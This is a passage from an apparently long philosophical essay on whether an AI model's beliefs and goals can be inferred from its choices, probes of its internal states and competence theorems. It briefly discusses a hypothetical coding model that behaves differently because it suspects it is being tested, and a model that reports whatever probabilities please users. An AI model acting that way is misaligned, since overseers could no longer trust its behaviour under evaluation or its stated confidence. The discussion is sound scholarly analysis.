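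People constantly work out what others want, make allowances for their mistakes, and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would determine the rest. Elliott's principle of charity is one such assumption.

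A more technical reply is to restrict the planner. Under the logit rule, for example, better options are always more likely to be chosen, so an assistant that usually buys cheap tickets can't want to waste money. Representation theorems avoid the problem in the same way, by fixing the decision rule in advance. But any systematic mistake then looks like a desire. An observer who assumed the logit rule would conclude that the assistant likes expensive tickets on Fridays, and that a model with a strong position bias wants to pick the first option.

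### Which propositions the agent has attitudes to

Another gap is that, before the first gamble, the observer has to supply the propositions that Elliott's theorem covers. Elliott thinks preferences can plausibly reveal which propositions an agent has utilities for, because someone who prefers one outcome to another has an attitude to both. He sees no equally direct way to find out which propositions an agent has credences in.

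Suppose we force a language model to choose among gambles on whether the number of bridges in Leeds is even. With enough of these choices, we can use Ramsey's formula to calculate a number. The model may have had a credence all along, formed one in response to the prompt, or chosen by some other method without having one. More gambles on bridges will make the number more precise, but we still won't know which of these is true.

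Savage's framework also leaves out many propositions in which agents clearly have credences. Elliott (2017) explains why in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. Savage's credence function covers only states and sets of states. When the coding model chooses between asking and not asking, every state has to be compatible with both acts, or there would be nothing to choose. "I will ask" is therefore true in some versions of each state and false in others, so it doesn't correspond to any set of states, and the theorem gives it no credence. The theorem also gives no credence to outcomes that depend on the choice, such as "the user will approve". Other theorems that treat acts as functions from states to outcomes have the same problem, even if they drop some of Savage's stronger assumptions.

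We could extend the credence function to cover these propositions, but the agent's preferences between acts would put no interesting limits on the new values. Elliott points out that many extensions would fit those preferences, including incoherent ones.

Some philosophers deny that anything is missing. Wolfgang Spohn argued that it is absurd for an agent to assign probabilities to acts that are entirely under its control, and that such probabilities play no role in rational decisions. Elliott finds this implausible. He knows from experience that he usually chooses a drink with caffeine, and he sees no reason to stop being confident of this while he decides. On Spohn's view, he could be confident today about what he will drink tomorrow, and confident afterwards about what he drank, but not while he is choosing. The standard rule for updating credences on evidence doesn't allow confidence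 to disappear and return in this way. Elliott is more sympathetic to Włodek Rabinowicz's suggestion that people have credences about their own acts but can't use them while deliberating.

Offering a model bets on its own acts is a poor way to measure its credences about them, because a model that will win $100 if it asks for permission has a new reason to ask. We could instead offer it a bet on what another copy will do with the same prompt, and treat the copy's act as a state like any other. Whether this bet reveals a credence about the model's own behaviour depends on whether the two conversations belong to the same agent.

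Jeffrey's theory does include propositions about acts, but it also assumes in advance that the agent has attitudes to a single set of endlessly divisible propositions.

### Few gambles and new situations

Observing more choices helps most when the only problem is that we have seen too few. For example, if a model values every dollar equally, seven consistent choices between a gamble on P and well-chosen sums of money narrow its credence in P to a range less than 0.01 wide. When data narrow a quantity to a range but not to one value, economists and statisticians call this *partial identification*. Inconsistent answers, by contrast, widen Elliott's intervals.

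It is harder to predict what an agent will do in one environment from watching it in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much we can infer. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, which represents how things in the world affect each other. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where we observed the agent. The observer can see these results and their utility to the agent.

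In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure. Under treatment A, 20% of all patients had healthy blood pressure and recovered, and under treatment B, 40% did. The system now has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The training data show what happens to the 40% who would have had healthy blood pressure anyway, but not what the system expects for the other 60%, who might all recover or all fail to.

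| | Certain to recover | Could go either way | Expected recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 60% | 20 to 80% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 60% | 40 to 100% |

The system may therefore believe that B is better than A by as much as 80 percentage points, or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that agree exactly on everything in training. In one, the recovery rates with the second drug are 20% for A and 80% for B. In the other, they are 80% for A and 40% for B. Two systems with these models would have behaved identically so far but would now choose different treatments.

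Their first theorem states exactly when we can rule a decision out. If the agent knows nothing else about the patient, it will not choose A if

P_B(z) × E_B[Y | z] > P_A(z) × E_A[Y | z] + 1 − P_A(z)

z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, such as healthy blood pressure. P_B(z) is how often z occurred in training under treatment B, E_B[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases, and utility runs from 0 to 1. The left side is the lowest average utility B could have after the change, and the right side is the highest A could have. With only two treatments, if the inequality fails both as written and with A and B swapped, A is better under some internal model consistent with the data and B is better under another.

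The result depends on how familiar the new situation is. Suppose 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure in training, and 80% of these recovered with B and 50% with A. B would then be worth at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and A at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, so we could be sure the system would choose B.

Observing the agent in several relevant environments tightens the bounds. If the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, we can't rule out any decision, no matter how much data we have.

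Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows the lowest advantage one treatment could have over the other in the system's view. A positive number would let us rule out the other treatment, and −1 means we have learned nothing.

| Assumption | B's advantage over A | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
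| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| We can't see its utility, but recovery satisfies it at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| We can't see its utility and know nothing about how it relates to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The last row matters most for language models, because we rarely know a model's utilities before we study its behaviour. We can use an agent's behaviour in one environment to narrow our predictions about its behaviour in another only if we also have some information about its utilities.

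Even when we know an agent's utilities, we can't determine some of its beliefs from its choices. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent thinks its decision is fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well under it if they had belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe how that person would have done, and we can't infer from any behaviour in training whether the agent thinks it is being fair.

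*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can handle a wide enough range of tasks, its behaviour encodes a model of its environment. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't show how the agent uses the model. Still, it suggests that watching an agent pursue many different goals reveals more about its beliefs than watching it pursue one goal many times.

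### Ignorance or indeterminacy

The table separates what every admissible assignment has in common from what differs between them.

| Source of ambiguity | Stays fixed | Varies | Do more choices help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-dependent utility | Each state's credence multiplied by its utility differences | How likely each state is, and how much it matters | Not without a proxy or something similar |
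| Jeffrey's transformation | The ranking of propositions, and the relative credences of equally good ones | Other credences, and sometimes their order | Only if they involve more extreme propositions |
| Unknown planner | The behaviour | The goals | No |
| Unknown domain | Credences within the set we supplied | Which propositions belong in the set | No |
| Few gambles | A range for each credence | The exact value | Yes |
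| New environment | A range for each option's expected utility | Which option the agent will choose | Yes, if they come from relevant environments |

When different assignments of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices, there may be a fact about which one is right that we don't know, or there may be no such fact. In Jeffrey's theory, for example, one assignment makes the applicant more confident of an offer than of the waiting list, and another does the reverse. On the interpretivist view, which Elliott mentions, having beliefs is just a matter of how well an interpretation makes sense of someone, so both assignments could be accurate. If that view is wrong, at most one of them is accurate.

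Elliott observes that treating the whole set of admissible assignments as an agent's state of mind is a new hypothesis, not a neutral summary of the old ones, though it may seem safer. It replaces an agent who has one credence function, which we can't identify, with an agent who has many and follows a more complicated rule, such as preferring P to Q only if every assignment in the set ranks P higher.

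Whether there is anything more to know depends on whether credences and utilities do anything besides produce the choices we observed. Tsakas thinks people have actual beliefs, which his method tries to find, but he notes that someone who disagrees could use his theorem to define belief instead. For the model that asks permission, there is a good case that it has a credence we don't know. A credence of 0.9 that the job is a test should affect not only whether the model asks, but also how it answers a direct question about its situation and what it would do if we persuaded it that half of such jobs are tests. If all this evidence supported one number, it would be odd to deny that the number was the model's credence, but if it supported different numbers in different tasks, there might be no single credence to find.

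It matters whether the train assistant wants to save money or waste it, because if we repaired its planner so that it always picked the best option, it would buy cheap tickets every day in one case and expensive ones in the other. It is much less clear what could distinguish an assistant that wants nothing and follows a fixed list from one that wants to do exactly what is on the list. These may be two descriptions of the same system, just as a length can be given in feet or metres.

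Indeterminacy seems most likely for propositions the agent has never considered. For example, before anyone mentions the bridges in Leeds, a model may have information relevant to how many there are and be disposed to give some answer if asked. There may be no further fact about whether it already has a credence that the number is even.

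## What evidence beyond choices can add

When several sets of credences and utilities fit an agent's choices equally well, we can still ask which of them makes the agent intelligible. In the early 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both wrote about this task, which they called *radical interpretation*. Lewis imagined that we know nothing about the mind of a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means by his words. As Chalmers explains, Davidson let the interpreter use only Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed every physical fact about him, including what goes on in his brain. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is closer to Davidson's version. We take this stance when we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals to predict what it will do, as people often do with a chess computer.

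*Interpretationism* turns this method into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), define it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify, because the definition doesn't mention consciousness or intelligence.

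Davidson and Lewis both relied on charity but understood it differently. Davidson's interpreter assumes that most of Karl's beliefs are true, while Lewis's assumes that Karl believes what we would believe given his evidence and training, including any mistakes we would make. If every clock in Karl's house is an hour slow, Lewis's interpreter will readily conclude that Karl is wrong about the time.

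### Excluding a bizarre belief

The principle of charity can rule out an attribution that fits every choice. Suppose a language model that books travel reads an email saying a meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday, then buys a train ticket for Tuesday. If a ticket for the wrong day has a utility of 0, two descriptions fit this purchase.

| | Ordinary description | Bizarre description |
|---|---|---|
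| Credence that the meeting is on Tuesday | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Credence that the meeting is on Monday | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Utility of the right ticket if the meeting is on Tuesday | 1 | 19 |
| Utility of the right ticket if the meeting is on Monday | 1 | 0.053 |
| Expected utility of a Tuesday ticket | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of a Monday ticket | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The bizarre description rescales the utilities state by state, so the two descriptions also agree about any other option that depends on the day of the meeting. But under the bizarre description, the model has read a clear email and concluded the opposite, with no evidence to support that belief. It also cares about 361 times as much about getting to a Tuesday meeting as to a Monday one, though nothing in its situation explains why.

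Charity helps much less with the coding model that asks for permission. The model may expect a test, or it may care more about tests. Developers put models through huge numbers of artificial tasks, so a credence of 0.9 that the current job is a test could be sensible. But if training rewarded the model for winning approval in those tasks, caring more about tests would also be understandable.

We can draw on a shared history to judge what is reasonable when we interpret other people, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we have no such history with a language model. They also consider Lewis's version of charity and reject it for practical reasons. Developers control a model's evidence, so they could in principle give it terrible but reasonable beliefs by training it on falsehoods. But it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model that has read most of the good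 text on the internet. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether the model is right about settled questions that it has had every chance to learn about. This is easier to check, but it does not cover whether the current job is a test, which is not a settled question of this kind.

A model's aims are also hard to guess. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that coding agents divide a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. Such an agent can naturally be described as wanting to meet the user's specification, though the user supplied that goal and the agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence what it does, with no clear order of priority.

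Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to interpreting models in this way, because a small change of wording can change what a model does. One of their answers is that each conversation is a separate agent. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and that models don't always say what they believe. This second answer would let us attribute stable desires to a model, but it would weaken much of our evidence about its beliefs, because a model that wants to please people may state whatever probability it expects them to like.

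### Goals and beliefs for any process

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out mathematically which beliefs and goals an interpreter could attribute to a system. The interpreter knows how likely the system is to produce each output after any sequence of inputs, and interprets the system by imagining an environment in which some event counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. This environment represents the system's beliefs and need not resemble the real one.

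Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, that behaviour is the only optimal one in an environment where doing anything else rules out success. For example, the travel model might buy a Tuesday ticket because it believes that any other action would make its goal permanently unattainable.

Unlike the representation theorems of Savage and Ramsey, which start from preferences, this result starts from behaviour. It also has no axioms that a system could violate, and it attributes a goal to the system but no scale of utilities. In a classical theorem, the rival interpretations are related by fairly simple transformations, such as a change of zero and unit, but here they can describe completely different worlds and goals.

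The framework also shows how part of a goal can end up in an attributed belief. Suppose an assistant has to get a message to an engineer at least once. It has already left one message, which had a 90% chance of reaching her. If she got it, she has gone home; otherwise, she is still at the depot. The assistant can make one more call, and it should ring the depot because telling her again at home would achieve nothing. An interpreter could explain this call by saying that the assistant thinks she is probably at home but cares only about the case in which she hasn't heard, or by saying that the assistant is certain she is at the depot.

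McGregor and colleagues permit both interpretations. The second follows from what they call *value-laden filtering*, in which the system updates its beliefs both on what it has observed and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. The principle of charity favours the first, since the assistant has seen nothing that would make it certain. But McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank permissible interpretations.

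Dennett would ask which interpretation is more useful. By that standard, the story about losing all hope is useless, because we can construct it only after we know everything the travel model will do. The interpretation based on the email lets us predict that the model will try to change the ticket if another email moves the meeting to Thursday.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Lewis allowed evidence from inside Karl's head, and researchers can likewise examine a language model's internal activity. They often do this with a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict some feature of a sentence from the network's activity as it processes that sentence. The probe doesn't receive the sentence itself, so if it can distinguish true sentences from false ones, the network's activity contains information about truth.

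Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. Decision theory starts with preferences, but they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a model. They therefore start with a candidate internal state and ask how well it plays the role of belief, which involves more than guiding behaviour.

*Accuracy* requires the state to match the truth on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know, since true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone isn't enough. One set of probes was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes were apparently detecting something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Even a better set of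 sentences might not distinguish truth from what most Westerners believe or what is easy to verify online.

*Coherence* requires the state to respect logic and probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when we reword a sentence. We can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident that it is both even and odd. However, many things besides belief are coherent, including what is true in a novel. Also, if a model's real credences are incoherent, a probe that we chose for its coherence might miss them, just as Savage's theorem would.

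*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work for every topic. If true and false sentences about cities differ along one direction in the network's activity, true and false sentences about plants should differ along the same direction. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction could change even between positive and negative statements about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work that found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negative.

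*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper.

### Editing a belief

Researchers have done something similar with a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers describes how the researchers then changed the internal pattern for a black piece on one square into the pattern for a white piece. The network's next moves suited the altered board better than the real one, as we would expect if the pattern was its belief about that square.

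Edits to language models have had messier results. In a 2022 experiment, researchers altered a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly there to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, because the network handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

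Internal evidence of this kind could settle some questions that choices leave open, but only if we know what number an internal state stands for. Suppose we find the coding model's internal state for "this job is a test" and weaken it. Both descriptions of the model predict the same behaviour after this edit, as they do after new evidence. For example, if the edit divides the odds of a test by 20, both imply that the model should stop asking for permission. They disagree only about the model's credence before the edit.

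We could estimate that credence by comparing the state with others whose strength we know. If it resembles the model's state for "a fair coin will land heads", the credence is probably about 0.5, and the model cares more about tests. If it resembles the state for drawing a red ball from an urn where nine of the ten balls are red, the model expects a test. This comparison requires the network to represent its confidence about coins, urns and its own situation in the same way. Such uniformity would let us measure a credence without assuming anything about utilities.

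Goals are harder to find. Chalmers points out that to train a probe we need to know the right answers, and we have no independent list of a model's goals. Behaviour after an edit can be ambiguous too. When researchers amplified an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The feature seems to be just the model's concept of the bridge, though the behaviour might look like a new desire.

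Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for explaining an AI system in terms of attitudes such as belief, desire and credence. Ideally, researchers would build a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning the game and a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen will win it. We could then read credences from the log without a representation theorem. Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Probes usually require researchers to choose the propositions in advance, and methods that discover features automatically are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. The reasoning a model writes before answering is an unreliable thought log because it is often incomplete or wrong about what led to the answer.

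### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

A state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede contrast belief with *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A barrister preparing a defence may assume her client is innocent without believing it. The things she accepts guide her actions and have to be fairly coherent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake them for beliefs.

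We can tell what someone believes from what they merely accept by changing the evidence or the stakes. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas what someone accepts may depend on the stakes. One check by Yamin and colleagues can serve as a test of this kind. They told the model how bad errors would be in the same prompt that asked for a probability. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed substantially, which is a reason to doubt that they were simply its beliefs.

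Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study a model's behaviour in a wide range of settings, varying its training, prompts, tools and memory of the conversation. They borrow the argument from neuroscience. Studies of weakly electric fish had relied on electrical signals that covered the whole animal, but scientists who watched the fish hunt realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tested these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

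The example is a good argument for using behaviour to decide what to look for inside a network. The scientists still had to examine the fish's nervous system to find the filter, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that behaviour can replace internal evidence.

### From competence to a world model

Another group of theorems derives something like beliefs from how well an agent performs, without any axioms about preferences. An agent performs well if it has low *regret*, the difference between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved.

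*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an agent that keeps its regret low when its environment changes in many ways. An observer knows the agent's utilities and sees what it decides after each change. By mixing two changes in different proportions, the observer can find where the agent's decision switches, much as Ramsey looked for points of indifference. Enough of these points determine which parts of the environment affect which others, and how strongly. The resulting causal model is exactly right, at least for everything that affects the agent's utility, if the agent's decisions are always the best possible, and approximately right if they are nearly the best.

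The proof in *General agents contain world models* uses many goals instead of many changes. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and we let a robot choose between opening it at most *k* times in 100 pushes and opening it more than *k* times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. It should switch when *k* is about 70, and we can use the switching point to infer the probability it acts on.

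*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent with low average regret on a set of betting tasks must have an internal state that makes predictions about its environment.

These theorems avoid some difficulties with preference axioms, but they reveal little about what an agent wants. The observer either already knows the agent's utilities or gives the agent a goal and assumes it will pursue that goal. A robot that handles every goal we set might do anything when left to itself. An accurate model of the world would be equally useful to an honest assistant and a deceptive one.

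The beliefs we can recover this way must also be nearly true. If the robot thought that the door opened on only 30% of pushes, it would choose the wrong goal for many values of *k*, and its regret would be too high for the theorem to apply. We might still infer its mistake from where it switched, but only by assuming that it chose the goal it considered more likely to succeed, which is the kind of decision rule that the competence theorems were meant to avoid assuming.

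### Doubts about credences and content

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think that models may well have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual ways of measuring those credences may not work. They examine three methods.

| Method | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | The model says it is 75% confident | The answer is a random sample and could have been different |
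| Repeating a question | The model says "yes" in 75 of 100 runs | The experimenter's settings affect how often each answer appears |
| Reading token probabilities | "Yes" has a probability of 75% | The probability belongs to a word, not to a proposition |

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, even though the network stays the same and so, presumably, does the model's credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is normally 1, and sampling from all tokens. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it.

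Token probabilities are also hard to turn into a single credence. We can add up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", and ignore irrelevant words such as "triangle". But if a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" a probability of 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them. The probabilities may also change when we reword the question.

The objection to asking for a number is the weakest of the three. Noisy answers can still be informative, and we can average them. Some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, nearly always give the same answer when asked again. The more serious concern is that we don't know what connects a model's answers to its credences, if it has any.

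Inferring credences from choices would avoid all three methods, but it wouldn't satisfy Keeling and Street either. They think researchers who attribute confidence to models want to understand how the models work, and so mean credences that help cause behaviour, not just a way of representing preferences.

Finding information about truth inside a network would not be enough either. Keeling and Street note that a probe could predict which sentences are true by detecting desires, if those desires were correlated with the truth. They also suggest that a model might find its way around a simulated space using only statistical patterns in language. The competence theorems partly answer this suggestion, since patterns that support good decisions across enough tasks and environments amount to a model of the environment. But the theorems don't show that the network stores this model as a list of propositions,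 each with a degree of confidence.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a single correct list. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies an argument from W. V. Quine and Davidson to thought logs. Even if we require an interpretation to make an agent's behaviour and internal organisation as rational as possible, several incompatible interpretations may do equally well. What a thought log contains would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

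How much this matters depends on how far the interpretations differ. If we interpreted the Othello network as believing a square was black when its internal pattern represented it as white, we would have trouble explaining its moves after the edit. But the network's beliefs could be about which pieces are black and which are white, or about which belong to the player whose turn it is and which to the opponent. Both descriptions can capture the same position, and Friedman and Duede report that probes give very different results depending on which pair of concepts researchers look for.
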